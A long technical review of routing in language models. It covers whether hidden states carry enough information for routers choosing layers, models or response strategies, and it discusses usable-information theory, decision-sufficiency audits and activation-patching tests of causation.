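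A gate can also respond mainly to the current token and use little of its context. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) examined learned gates that weaken what attention heads retrieve. Over 262,000 tokens of text, the identity of the current token explained 77% to 81% of the variance in the gate values, or 70% to 75% for tokens that appeared at least 50 times. A lookup table with one value per token would therefore have reproduced most of the gates' behaviour on ordinary text. The gates did not depend on the token alone, however, since they also responded when the researchers injected junk that left the token unchanged.

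This suggests adding a third router to the comparison, one whose only input is the token's identity. *T-LoopFormer* (2026), which runs tokens through the same block of layers several times, uses a similar design. A two-layer network uses each token's initial hidden state to set the number of passes in advance, so nothing computed during the passes can change the decision.

### Choosing which model should answer

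Some routers choose among whole models, and here the input-blind alternative is easy to define: always use the same model. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, an October 2026 study, included this baseline. They used two collections of recorded results, RouterBench, with 11 models and 34,771 prompts, and SPROUT, with 13 models and 43,887 prompts. Sending prompt x to model m earns

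u(x, m) = r(x, m) − λ c(x, m),

where r is the quality of the answer from 0 to 1, c is its cost in dollars, and λ sets how much cost matters. The study averages results over 13 values of λ.

Torti and colleagues ran each prompt through the first 21 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used the hidden state of the last token to represent it. They compared this with the output of GTE, an encoder trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. A simple routing rule finds the 100 training prompts with the most similar vectors and averages each model's quality and cost on them. Another, called Family Adaptation, estimates how closely a prompt resembles each benchmark in the training data and uses these estimates to weight each model's average results on those benchmarks. The test prompts came from benchmarks left out of the router's training data.

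| Routing rule | RouterBench, GTE | RouterBench, hidden state | SPROUT, GTE | SPROUT, hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 nearest prompts | 0.6615 | 0.7007 | 0.7529 | 0.7731 |
| Family Adaptation | 0.7006 | 0.7157 | 0.7603 | 0.7767 |

A policy that ignores the prompt and always uses the best single model for each λ, chosen from the training data, scored 0.6618 on RouterBench and 0.7575 on SPROUT. The nearest-prompt rule did no better than this policy with GTE vectors, but clearly beat it with hidden states. Switching to hidden states improved six of the seven routing rules on RouterBench and all seven on SPROUT. This is good evidence that a hidden state can help a simple router make a better choice.

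Much of the gain on RouterBench seems to come from detecting whether the prompt asks for a multiple-choice or a free-form answer. The nearest prompts had the same answer format 99.9% of the time with hidden states and 76.4% of the time with GTE. When Torti and colleagues restricted GTE's neighbours to prompts with the same format, its score rose to 0.6974, closing more than 90% of the gap to the hidden-state score. On SPROUT, the same restriction closed only about a quarter of the gap. The restriction also changed which benchmarks supplied the neighbours, so format may not be the only cause.

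Most of the gain on RouterBench came from better cost estimates. Combining GTE's quality estimates with cost estimates from hidden states gave 0.6965, while combining GTE's cost estimates with quality estimates from hidden states gave 0.6754. On SPROUT, the quality estimates mattered more.

When cost didn't matter (λ = 0), no router beat the best single model on unfamiliar benchmarks. To beat it, a router must find prompts where the strongest model fails and a weaker one succeeds. Torti and colleagues note that some of these cases may depend on the particular response each model happened to give. The layer-skipping oracle benefited from the same kind of luck. Their results therefore support using hidden states to balance quality against cost, but don't yet support using them to find the model most likely to be right.

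### Predicting whether the model's own answer is right

That study used the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only to describe the prompt, since the model was not one of the candidates. In *ReLope*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested routers that read the hidden states of the model whose answer they judge. A small vision-language model answers first. The router then predicts whether the answer is correct and sends the question to a larger model if its confidence is low.

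The predictions were measured by AUC, the probability that a router gives a random correct answer a higher score than a random wrong one. A router that scores answers at random has an AUC of 50%. On A-OKVQA, a set of questions about images, a standard probe of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's last-token hidden state reached 81.94%, so the hidden state clearly carries information about correctness. The seven other existing routers in the comparison, which used signals such as agreement between sampled answers, all scored lower.

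Correctness was easier to predict when a caption replaced the image. The probe's AUC rose to 85.25%, even though the model's accuracy fell from 78.78% to 68.73%. Adding an unrelated image to the caption lowered the AUC only slightly, to 84.73%. The link between hidden states and correctness was also weaker with images on two statistical measures that involve no trained classifier. Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence that the difficulty lies in the hidden state, not in the classifier that reads it. They acknowledge that the comparison is only descriptive, because replacing the image changes which questions the model answers correctly. For example, a caption that omits an important detail might cause mistakes that are unusually easy to predict.

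They then tried two ways to give the classifier a better vector. Attention Probe learns a weighted average of the hidden states at all positions, including image positions. ReLope copies one layer and trains small adjustments to the copy so that its output predicts correctness, while a noisy bottleneck helps filter out irrelevant detail. The model still uses the original layer to generate the answer. The table shows AUC with images for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three benchmarks and includes a standard probe whose classifier has about as many parameters as ReLope.

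| Router | MMMU | A-OKVQA | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 76.61 | 81.94 | 83.65 |
| Standard probe, larger classifier | 78.65 | 83.87 | 86.13 |
| Attention Probe | 78.36 | 84.06 | 86.11 |
| ReLope | 80.79 | 86.24 | 91.78 |

Attention Probe reduced the gap between images and captions from 3.31 to 1.25 points, but enlarging the standard probe's classifier helped just as much on all three benchmarks. The smaller gap suggests that the last position was a poor place to read from, but the classifier was also part of the problem. We can't tell from these scores whether the last hidden state lacked the extra information or only made it hard to use.

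ReLope had the highest AUC in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Its copied layer receives the same frozen hidden states that Attention Probe averages, so its gain over Attention Probe must come from processing them differently. This fits the earlier suggestion that hidden states are poorly suited to routing because training shaped them for another purpose.

The gains did not always carry over to new kinds of question. ReLope scored 93.56% on MathVision, a set of visual mathematics problems, when trained on that benchmark, but 66.83% when trained only on the other four benchmarks. A method that needs no training scored 82.59%. Predicting correctness also does not always identify the best route, because escalation helps only if the larger model does better and sometimes replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

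### The same router with and without the input

A direct test would retrain the routers of a system such as Dr.LLM or informed routing with a constant vector in place of the hidden state. Everything else would stay the same, including the training labels, the available options and the average amount of computation. Retraining is essential, as it is with router memories, because a router may rely on an input it could have learned to do without.

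Glavas and colleagues made this comparison, but only with linear controllers and two fairly small models. The comparison would be more informative with routers of several sizes, including some that read only the token's identity. Researchers could also sample several responses for each route, so that one lucky answer doesn't make a bad route look good.

If the version with the hidden state performs better, the hidden state helps identify the best route, though it might not be sufficient. Equal performance would be harder to interpret, because the hidden state might lack the necessary information, the routers might be unable to extract it, or the best route might barely vary between inputs.

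## Is the missing information absent, or only hard to use?

A router that reads a hidden state can choose badly for either of two reasons. The hidden state may lack information that the best route depends on, in which case the designer has to give the router something else to read. Or the hidden state may contain the information in a form the router cannot use, in which case a more flexible routing rule or more training could be enough.

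Experiments with routers rarely show whether information is missing from the hidden state or only hard to extract from it. When Zeng and colleagues predicted whether a model's answer was right, a larger classifier helped as much as access to every position, so part of the difficulty was in reading the last hidden state. But the larger classifier still made mistakes, which could be due to missing information or to information it still couldn't extract.

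To tell whether information is absent or only hard to use, researchers can measure how much information a particular kind of predictor can extract from a representation. They can also calculate the lowest loss that any decision rule could achieve with a given input, without training a predictor.

### What a given kind of predictor can extract

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. Each predictor f reads the hidden state H and gives a probability to every possible value of the target D. The lowest average uncertainty that the family can reach is

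U_V(D | H) = the smallest average of −log₂ f(D | H), over all f in V.

Let U_V(D) be the same quantity for predictors that receive no input. The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that H provides:

I_V(H → D) = U_V(D) − U_V(D | H).

The family must also allow a predictor to ignore its input, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, I_V(H → D) equals the ordinary mutual information I(D; H). For one family of linear predictors, it equals R² times the variance of the target.

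The two-bit example shows how far usable information can fall below mutual information. Suppose the hidden state H holds a and b, and the target D is a XOR b. The hidden state determines the target, so I(D; H) is 1 bit. A linear probe computes w₁a + w₂b + c and converts it to the probability that D = 1. Starting from a probe that always outputs 50–50, a small increase in w₁ improves the prediction for (1,0) and worsens the prediction for (1,1) by the same amount. The effects of small changes to w₂ and c cancel in the same way. Because the average loss is convex in the weights, this means no linear probe does better than 50–50, and the usable information is zero.

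The result depends partly on how we score predictions. If a linear rule only has to answer 0 or 1, it can get three of the four inputs right by answering 1 unless both bits are 0, but no linear rule gets all four right.

A later layer can make a XOR b available to a linear probe. If the layer's feed-forward part computes the product ab and adds it to the hidden state, the probe can compute a XOR b as a + b − 2ab. The linearly usable information rises from zero to 1 bit, although the mutual information was 1 bit all along.

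| What the hidden state holds | Mutual information with a XOR b | Linearly usable information |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| a and b | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| a, b and ab | 1 bit | 1 bit |

A linear probe cannot distinguish the top two rows, although the information is absent in one and present in the other. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) defines the V-entropy gap, which does distinguish them. It is the uncertainty left to the best predictor in V minus the uncertainty left to the best predictor of any kind. The gap is zero when the state holds only a, because no predictor could do better than a linear one, and 1 bit when the state holds a and b. However, to calculate the gap we need to know how well an unrestricted predictor could do, which is usually what is in dispute.

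Xu and colleagues illustrate the same point with encryption. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with its topic as the original message, since unlimited computation could decrypt it. But a program that classifies ordinary text can use only the decrypted version. Decryption therefore creates usable information, even though processing can never create mutual information. In the same way, processing between layers can make a router work better at a later layer than at an earlier one, which injectivity alone could not explain.

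### Usable information across layers

Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, measured this effect in small networks. Each network received the mix of colours on a checkerboard and the colours of several targets, and had to output the direction of the target that matched the checkerboard's dominant colour. The researchers trained separate decoders to read the colour and the direction from each layer. In a network with ten colours and ten directions, usable information about the direction increased with depth, while usable information about the colour fell almost to zero by the last layer. A router that needed the colour would therefore have to read an early layer. The measurement relied on a trained decoder, though, so the colour may not have been completely gone from the last layer.

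Large transformers seem to discard much less information. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three vision-language models and asked whether a particular object was present. Linear probes of the hidden states recovered almost every property of the scene with near-perfect accuracy, including the colours and materials of background objects that the question never mentioned. The main exception was the object's position on a three-by-three grid. They note that a transformer's residual connections tend to prevent information loss. The fully connected networks in the checkerboard study had no such connections.

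*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result for grammar. Linear probes could remove nearly all uncertainty about whether a noun or verb was singular or plural at every layer of the language model BERT.

These results make it less likely that a hidden state lacks a simple property of the input. They are weaker evidence about routing, because the best route may depend on a complicated combination of properties. Fedzechkina and colleagues also report the best layer for each property, whereas a router usually must use one layer chosen in advance.

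### Adding the input to a probe

Probing experiments often compare a representation with a baseline by training a separate probe on each. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that this comparison can miss information the baseline lacks. For example, a representation might encode a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it ambiguous, as with "run". Most words aren't ambiguous, so a probe of this representation would do worse than a probe of the word alone. The comparison would wrongly suggest that the representation adds nothing, even though it resolves the ambiguous cases.

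Their solution is to give the baseline B to both probes. One probe reads B together with the representation R, and the other reads B together with a vector of zeros. If we score the probes by their average uncertainty, the improvement estimates

I_V(R → D | B) = U_V(D | B) − U_V(D | B, R).

The method changed a conclusion about ELMo, a language model with two layers above its word embeddings. In the ordinary comparison, the advantage over the embeddings in predicting parts of speech fell from 0.20 bits at the lower layer to 0.16 bits at the upper one. When the probe at each layer also received the embeddings, the advantage fell only from 0.22 to 0.20 bits. Half of the apparent decline was therefore a loss of information that the embeddings already supplied. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer, information about parts of speech that was not in the embeddings also lasted into deeper layers than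 it had appeared to in the ordinary comparison.

We can turn conditional probing into a test of sufficiency by making the hidden state the baseline and adding the input:

gain = U_V(D | H) − U_V(D | H, X).

If V contains every possible predictor, the gain is I(D; X | H), which is zero exactly when H is sufficient. In practice, X could be the token embeddings or the hidden states at other positions. The target D must be the best route, not the route taken, so someone must first run the available options to find which works best.

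With a restricted probe family, the test can show a gain when the hidden state is sufficient, or no gain when it isn't. Suppose the target is again a XOR b and the probes are linear. If the hidden state holds a and b, giving the probe an encoding of the input that includes the product ab yields a gain of 1 bit, because the added encoding is easier to use. If the hidden state holds only a, giving the probe b yields no gain. The hidden state lacked a necessary bit, but a linear probe can't use it.

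Repeating the test with more flexible probes helps distinguish missing information from information that is hard to use. If the gain disappears once the probes can multiply two numbers, the hidden state probably held the information in a form that linear probes could not use. If the gain persists across increasingly flexible probes, the information is more likely to be missing.

### Memorising the sample

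Suppose we record a hidden state and the best route for each of 1,000 prompts, and no two hidden states are identical. A lookup table from hidden states to best routes will then be right for all 1,000 prompts. This would also be true if we replaced the hidden states with random serial numbers, which hold no information about the prompts.

Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, prove more generally that if every vector in a finite sample is distinct and any rule is allowed, the best rule that reads the vectors does as well on the sample as the best rule with full information. Injectivity implies that hidden states from different prompts will almost always be distinct. Even a linear probe reading vectors of 4,096 numbers can usually memorise any yes-or-no labelling of up to 4,097 examples.

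Testing the probe on new prompts exposes memorisation, but it doesn't settle whether the hidden state contains all the relevant information. If the probe predicts the best route well on these prompts, the hidden state must contain some of that information, but it may lack other information that would have improved the prediction. If the probe predicts badly, the information may be absent, the probe family may be too restricted, or the training set may have been too small.

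More data helps with the last of these. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information. The bound grows with the flexibility of the predictor family and shrinks as the sample gets larger. For one family of linear predictors, with inputs and targets of length at most 1, the error is at most about 0.32 nats with 10,000 examples and 0.03 nats with a million, at 90% confidence. Reaching the same precision with a more flexible family takes more examples, but a simpler family may be unable to use what the hidden state contains.

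### Four levels of loss

Li and Shen avoid these difficulties by studying controllers that receive only a few possible inputs. Different cases then often share an input, so a lookup table cannot treat each case separately, and the best possible rule is easy to calculate.

Their controller chooses whether a language model should ask for clarification, decline or assist. Each case consists of a situation, a policy that says what the model may do, and the relevant evidence. Every strategy has a loss between 0 and 1 in every case, which reflects the safety and quality of the response. Li and Shen compare four average losses:

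| Level | Who chooses the strategy |
|---|---|
| R_full | The best rule with full information about the case |
| R_best | The best rule of any kind that reads only the controller's input |
| R_family | The best rule in an allowed family, such as linear rules, that reads this input |
| R_fitted | The rule that training actually produced |

Each level is at least as high as the one above it. The differences between neighbouring levels add up to the controller's total excess loss:

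R_fitted − R_full = (R_best − R_full) + (R_family − R_best) + (R_fitted − R_family).

Li and Shen call the three terms on the right the information gap, the accessibility gap and the fitting gap. Only a different input can reduce the information gap. A more flexible family can reduce the accessibility gap, and better training can reduce the fitting gap. The input is decision-sufficient when the information gap is zero.

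The two-bit example shows why the total alone is uninformative. Suppose the right choice is a XOR b, each error costs 1, and the family consists of linear rules that answer 0 or 1. One controller reads both bits but has learned the rule "answer a". Another reads only a and uses the same rule.

| Controller reads | Total excess loss | Information gap | Accessibility gap | Fitting gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
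| a and b | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| a only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Both controllers are wrong half the time. Better training would halve the error of the controller that reads both bits, and a nonlinear rule would remove the remaining error. Neither change would help the controller that reads only a.

Usable information describes the best predictor in a family, so it does not include the fitting gap. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives an example of two systems that each have 1 bit of usable information, even though one makes no errors and the other is wrong half the time.

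Unlike a measure of information, the audit also ignores lost details that never change which strategy is best.

### Finding the best rule

To calculate R_best, Li and Shen group the cases that give the controller the same input. Because the controller must treat every case in a group alike, they average each strategy's loss over the group and select the strategy with the lowest average. R_best is the sum of these lowest averages, weighted by how common each group is. The calculation requires no training, and choosing at random between strategies cannot improve the result.

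They illustrate the calculation with two requests from their data. Both fall under a policy that allows help with respectful communication about disability accommodations but forbids fabricated medical documents. One request is for a polite acknowledgement, accessible meeting formats and a referral to the right office. The other is for a fake letter from a clinician. The controller receives the policy and two on/off features from a sparse autoencoder, and both features are off for both requests.

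| Request | Ask | Decline | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement and referral | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
| Fake letter | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| Average | 0.425 | 0.3125 | 0.400 |

With full information, the controller would assist with the acknowledgement and decline the fake letter, for a mean loss of (0 + 0.100) / 2 = 0.050. With identical inputs, it has to treat both requests the same way. The best option is then to decline both, which refuses the person with the legitimate request and gives a mean loss of 0.3125. The information gap is the difference, 0.2625. Li and Shen selected this pair after looking at the results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

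It might seem enough to check every pair of cases with the same input for a conflict like this. A second example shows that it isn't:

| Case | Ask | Decline | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is best for cases 1 and 2, assisting for cases 1 and 3, and declining for cases 2 and 3. Any two cases therefore share a best strategy, but no strategy is best for all three. If the cases are equally common, every strategy has an average loss of 1/3, while knowing which case applies would reduce the loss to zero.

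This cannot happen with sufficiency in the strict sense. If cases 1 and 2 give the same probabilities for the target, and so do cases 2 and 3, then all three must agree. Chedid's test, which looks for two inputs with the same representation and different predictions, can therefore detect any failure of strict sufficiency. But when some cases have several equally good choices, cases 1 and 2 can share a best choice, and so can cases 2 and 3, even if cases 1 and 3 do not.

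Li and Shen prove that the search never needs to check groups larger than the number of strategies. With three strategies, checking pairs and triples is enough. Among 96 cases there are 4,560 pairs and 142,880 triples, which a computer can check quickly. Li and Shen reproduced the three-case conflict only in a constructed benchmark. A candidate they found in natural-language data disappeared when they repeated the test, so the practical importance of such conflicts is unknown.

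### Two features in SmolLM2

The main audit used SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model. Li and Shen trained two sparse autoencoders on the hidden states of one layer, using different random seeds. For each autoencoder, they ranked features by how much each one alone would reduce the controller's loss on a set of fitting cases. They kept the top two and gave the controller only each feature's on/off state.

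Two people rated the model's responses for safety, adherence to the policy, usefulness, factual accuracy and overall quality. They rated one response for each strategy in each of 176 synthetic cases. Ninety-six cases came from new policy areas that Li and Shen had not used to select features. The other 80 came from the original collection and included some areas they had used. The table gives the information gap with and without the policy text.

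| Cases | Autoencoder | Gap, features only | Gap, features and policy | 95% interval with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 new | 1 | 0.1484 | 0.1166 | 0.0881 to 0.1420 |
| 96 new | 2 | 0.1334 | 0.1082 | 0.0862 to 0.1299 |
| 80 original | 1 | 0.0776 | 0.0345 | 0.0181 to 0.0526 |
| 80 original | 2 | 0.0990 | 0.0353 | 0.0153 to 0.0594 |

On the new cases, the best rule with full information had a loss of 0.1864. Restricting the controller to the policy and two features raised the lowest possible loss to 0.3030 or 0.2946, an increase of around 60%. Training could not remove this difference on the recorded scores.

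Two on/off features can form four combinations. Li and Shen calculated that three labels could separate the 96 new cases perfectly if each case was labeled with a best strategy. The selected features therefore had enough capacity but grouped the cases badly.

The size of the gap depends strongly on how the responses are scored. When another language model rated the responses to the 96 new cases, with five responses for each strategy, the gaps were 0.0460 and 0.0430, less than half as large. The rank correlation between automatic and human scores was only 0.379.

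Noise in the scores can also make a gap appear where none exists, through the same kind of luck that helped the layer-skipping oracle. Suppose two cases share an input, there are two strategies, and every response is equally likely to score 0 or 1. The real gap is zero, but a calculation based on one response per case and strategy would give an average loss of 0.25 with full information and about 0.31 with a shared choice.

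Li and Shen acknowledge that picking the lowest of several noisy scores causes bias, and that adding more cases does not remove it. Their intervals don't account for this bias because they come from resampling whole policy areas, which changes each area's weight but not the recorded scores. All eight areas had positive gaps in the new cases, so every resample had to give a positive gap too. The human results therefore establish a gap on the recorded scores, but the gap for future responses could be considerably smaller.

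### Qwen2.5 and Phi

The experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B separate all three gaps. They use automatic scores on 96 cases, and the controller sees only the features.

| Controller's input | R_full | R_best | R_family | R_fitted | Information gap | Accessibility gap | Fitting gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 features, layer 17 | 0.338 | 0.494 | 0.530 | 0.541 | 0.156 | 0.036 | 0.011 |
| 16 features, layer 19 | 0.338 | 0.398 | 0.444 | 0.466 | 0.060 | 0.047 | 0.022 |

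With two features, missing information accounts for about three-quarters of the excess loss. With 16 features, it accounts for a little under half, and a better rule would reduce the loss by a comparable amount, so the same controller can route badly both because it lacks information and because it makes poor use of the information it has.

The best single choice for all cases would have had a loss of about 0.541. The trained controller with two features did no better, although the best rule using those features would have had a loss of 0.494. Someone who saw only the trained controller's performance might have concluded that the features were useless.

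Li and Shen then kept the same 16 features and allowed more flexible rules. The accessibility gap was 0.047 for linear rules, 0.007 for rules that could also use products of two features, and zero for rules that could use products of three. The two-bit example has the same pattern, since a linear rule fails there unless the product ab is one of its inputs. Increasing the number of fitting cases from 16 to 144 reduced the average fitting gap from 0.130 to zero, but only on the fixed set from which those cases came.

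Supplying the policy text reduced Qwen's information gap to 0.137 with two features and 0.039 with 16. In Phi-4-mini, with two features and the policy, the gaps for the two autoencoders were 0.0557 and 0.0491 on the original 96 cases and 0.0436 and 0.0331 on the newer 96. For the first autoencoder on the original cases, a controller with no input would have had a gap of 0.1377. The two features reduced it to 0.1110, and adding the policy reduced it to 0.0557. The policy alone would have left the gap at 0.1377, so on these cases the policy text helped only when combined with the features.

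The gaps stayed positive when Li and Shen replaced Phi's automatic evaluator with a different one. We can't use these numbers to rank the three models, because they used different prompts and scoring rules for Qwen2.5 than for the other two.

### From selected features to the whole hidden state

None of these audits tested a full hidden state. Information could have been lost at any of four steps: when the model computed the hidden state, when the autoencoder encoded it, when Li and Shen selected a few features, or when they reduced each feature to on or off. They compared only the starting point with the end point, so their results don't show where the loss occurred.

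The later steps may have missed the information. On ordinary validation text, the error of Phi's first autoencoder in reconstructing hidden states was about 1.5% of their squared length. On the original audit cases, the error was 31% of their squared length and 17 times as large as the variation between cases, so the autoencoder could easily have missed details that distinguished them. Li and Shen also ranked features individually, so they would have overlooked a pair that was useful only in combination, as in the XOR example.

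Each step can only keep the information gap the same or widen it, so the gap for the full hidden state, with the policy supplied, lies between zero and the gap for the selected features. For SmolLM2's new cases, that upper limit is 0.1166 for one autoencoder and 0.1082 for the other. The audit doesn't narrow these ranges further.

Adding more features seems to bring the gap down to zero:

| Features, with policy | SmolLM2 gap, autoencoder 1 | SmolLM2 gap, autoencoder 2 |
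|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1166 | 0.1082 |
| 4 | 0.0972 | 0.0523 |
| 8 | 0.0647 | 0.0122 |
| 16 | 0.0159 | 0.0000 |
| 32 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |

As the number of features grows, fewer cases share an input, and the best rule becomes a lookup table. In Li and Shen's records for Phi, with the policy supplied, 96% of the original cases shared their input with another case when the controller had two features. The share fell to 47% with eight features, 4% with 16 and zero with 32. Once every case has its own input, the gap on the sample must be zero even if the features are meaningless, so a zero gap with 32 features doesn't show that they are sufficient.

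A full hidden state is already at this extreme, because nearly every prompt has its own vector. An auditor can still group nearby vectors, but grouping could itself discard information. Li and Shen show how to allow for this if each strategy's expected loss changes gradually from one vector to the next. If it changes by at most L per unit of distance, and no group is wider than h, grouping raises the lowest possible loss by at most 2Lh. With L = 1 and h = 0.02, for example, a gap of 0.12 for the grouped vectors would imply a gap of at least 0.08 for the originals, apart from sampling error.

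Li and Shen haven't established a value of L for any of these models, and it may be very large. In the earlier example of a hidden state equal to a + 0.001b, changing b moves the hidden state by only 0.001 but reverses the correct answer to a XOR b. L would have to be at least 1,000, so the bound is useless unless the groups are small enough to separate the two values of b. Assuming a small L means assuming that the hidden state doesn't store important information in tiny differences, which defenders of injectivity say it can do. The assumption may still be reasonable for a practical router, since noise and rounding would prevent the router from using such differences reliably.

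## Does the hidden state cause the decision, or only predict it?

Usable information and decision audits both measure what someone could learn from a hidden state, not whether the model uses that information. A hidden state can predict a choice perfectly even when the model bases that choice on something else.

Suppose a hidden state has two entries, u and v, which are equal on every prompt. The model refuses a request if u is positive, and no later layer uses v. A probe of v predicts every refusal, and v is statistically sufficient for the decision, because the prompt adds no information about the decision once we know v. But changing v would never change the decision. If injectivity holds, this situation is common. Each last-position hidden state then identifies the prompt, so the model's choice is a function of that state even if the state doesn't affect the choice.

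In an MoE router, the hidden state causes the decision, because engineers built the router to compute its choice from that state. The cause is harder to establish for choices that a network makes internally, such as whether to refuse or which method to use on a problem. To find out whether the hidden state causes these, researchers have to change it and see whether the choice changes.

### Copying a state from one run into another

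The standard way to test whether a hidden state causes a decision is activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". An experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal vectors, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one vector with the saved one. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the copied vector was enough to cause the change.

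More generally, let A and B be prompts that lead to different decisions. We copy a state from the run on A into the run on B, leave everything else in that run alone, and check whether the decision changes to A's. If it does, the state is causally sufficient. The entry v in the example above is statistically sufficient but would fail this test.

The meaning of a successful copy depends on how much we copy. Copying a whole layer state between prompts of equal length always reproduces A's next-token probabilities, so it only checks the code. Copying the hidden state at one position does test the model, because it can fail, as it did in the earlier two-token example. If it succeeds, whatever distinguishes A from B for this decision has reached that position by that layer.

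An experimenter can also copy only part of a hidden state. If A's state is (3, 1) and B's is (−1, 2), copying A's first entry into B's state gives (3, 2). The copied part is usually a direction or a subspace (a set of directions) rather than a single entry. If the copy changes B's decision to A's, the result supports a more specific claim about which part of the state carries the decision, but the edited state may be one that no prompt would produce.

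A positive result doesn't show where the model made the decision. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Copying the neuron's output into a run on random words is enough to restore "Prize", because that output already reflects the head and both words. Copying only the head's output fails, because the neuron also needs "Peace". Similarly, the hidden state at the last position after the last layer always passes the test for the next token, even if the model determined that token 20 layers earlier.

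### Restoring a state and removing it

Denoising copies a state from a run that shows some behaviour into one that doesn't, to test whether the state is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising overwrites a state in the run that shows the behaviour, to test whether the behaviour needs that state. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results.

Suppose a model refuses only when two components, P and Q, are both active. Restoring P alone does not produce a refusal because Q is still inactive, but removing P stops the refusal. If either component is instead enough on its own, restoring P produces a refusal, but removing P has no effect because Q is still active. The table gives the natural reading of each pair of results.

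| Restoring the state | Removing the state | Conclusion for the prompts tested |
|---|---|---|
| Brings the decision back | Stops the decision | The state carries the decision, and nothing else fully replaces it |
| Brings the decision back | Changes nothing | The state is enough, but another pathway is too |
| Changes nothing | Stops the decision | The model needs the state together with something else |
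| Changes nothing | Changes nothing | No evidence that the model uses the state, however well it predicts the decision |

The effect of removing a hidden state depends on what replaces it. Suppose a network picks expert 1 when u + v is positive, and u and v are both 1 on some prompt. Replacing u with −3, its value on another prompt, makes the sum −2 and changes the expert. Setting u to zero makes the sum 1, so the network still picks expert 1. The first edit shows that u can change the choice, and the second shows that v was enough to produce the same choice on this prompt without u.

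*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly describes what patching finds as a "control handle" that is sufficient but not necessary. To show that a component was necessary, one must establish that a specific output would have been different without it, and state what the comparison holds fixed. Running both denoising and noising is a practical step towards this.

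Removing a state can also make it look less important than it is. Some attention heads are backups that become active when another head stops working. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 2 to the score of the right answer would lower the score by only 0.6.

Either test detects only what differs between the two prompts. Comparing a prompt about the Colosseum with one about the Louvre can locate the part of the model that handles the landmark, but not the part that identifies the language as English. The results also apply only to the kinds of prompt tested.

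### RouteBench: a route that nobody built

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Grounding latent algorithm routing in transformer reasoning*, used patching to study a routing decision inside networks that have no router. In each episode of their benchmark, RouteBench, a transformer receives 32 examples, each pairing 24 numbers with an answer, and must give the answer for a new set of 24 numbers. The process that generates the examples, called the regime, varies between episodes, and different statistical methods, called solvers, work best in different regimes.

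Ridge regression shrinks all its coefficients towards zero, while lasso sets many of them to exactly zero, which helps when only a few of the 24 numbers matter. Huber regression gives outliers less weight. A nearest-neighbour method bases its answer on the most similar examples. RouteBench contrasts regimes in pairs, and the table shows how much worse performance gets when each regime is given the solver that suits the other.

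| Regime | Best solver | Its error | Error of the other regime's solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few numbers matter | Lasso | 0.149 | 0.375 |
| Many numbers matter | Ridge | 0.149 | 0.333 |
| Clean data | Ridge | 0.156 | 0.182 |
| Data with outliers | Huber | 0.162 | 0.315 |
| One rule everywhere | Ridge | 0.164 | 0.246 |
| Different local rules | Nearest neighbours | 0.151 | 0.274 |

Zhang and Ma trained transformers with 44 million to 612 million parameters to predict the next token, without telling them the regime or the best solver. Their hypothesis is that the computation has the form

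e → h(e) → ρ(e) → ŷ(e).

The episode e produces a hidden state h, the hidden state determines a route ρ (the kind of solver to imitate), and the route determines how the network computes its answer ŷ. In causal form, the sufficiency assumption is that the episode affects the route only through h. The route alone cannot determine the answer, because every solver also needs the examples.

They require three kinds of evidence before describing a network as routing. Structural necessity means the preferred solver changes predictably when the regime changes but the text format doesn't. Nuisance invariance means the preferred solver stays the same when only the format changes. Causal editability means targeted edits to hidden states can change the preferred solver more strongly than they damage the answer. A network could meet the first two requirements even if the hidden state under study only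 predicted the route, so the causal claim depends on the third.

### Inferring the route from the answer

Nobody can observe the route directly, so Zhang and Ma infer it from the solver whose answer is closest to the network's:

inferred route = the k that minimises |f(e) − A_k(e)|,

where f(e) is the network's answer and A_k(e) is solver k's. Suppose ridge gives 2.0, Huber 2.1, lasso 2.6 and nearest neighbours 3.4. If the network answers 2.5, its inferred route is lasso. But a network that simply averaged the ridge and lasso answers would give 2.3, which is closest to Huber, a solver it never used. Zhang and Ma accordingly treat the inferred route as a behavioural proxy and check how results change with the margin between the closest and second-closest solvers.

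The network with 306 million parameters had a route F1 of 84.1 out of 100, which measures how well the inferred routes match the best solver for each regime. Its error was 0.167, compared with 0.239 for the best single solver and 0.150 for an oracle that knows the regime, so it closed (0.239 − 0.167) / (0.239 − 0.150) = 80.9% of the gap between the single solver and the oracle. A trained mixture that blends the solvers' answers in different proportions for each episode closed 61.8% of the gap and had an F1 of 72.8.

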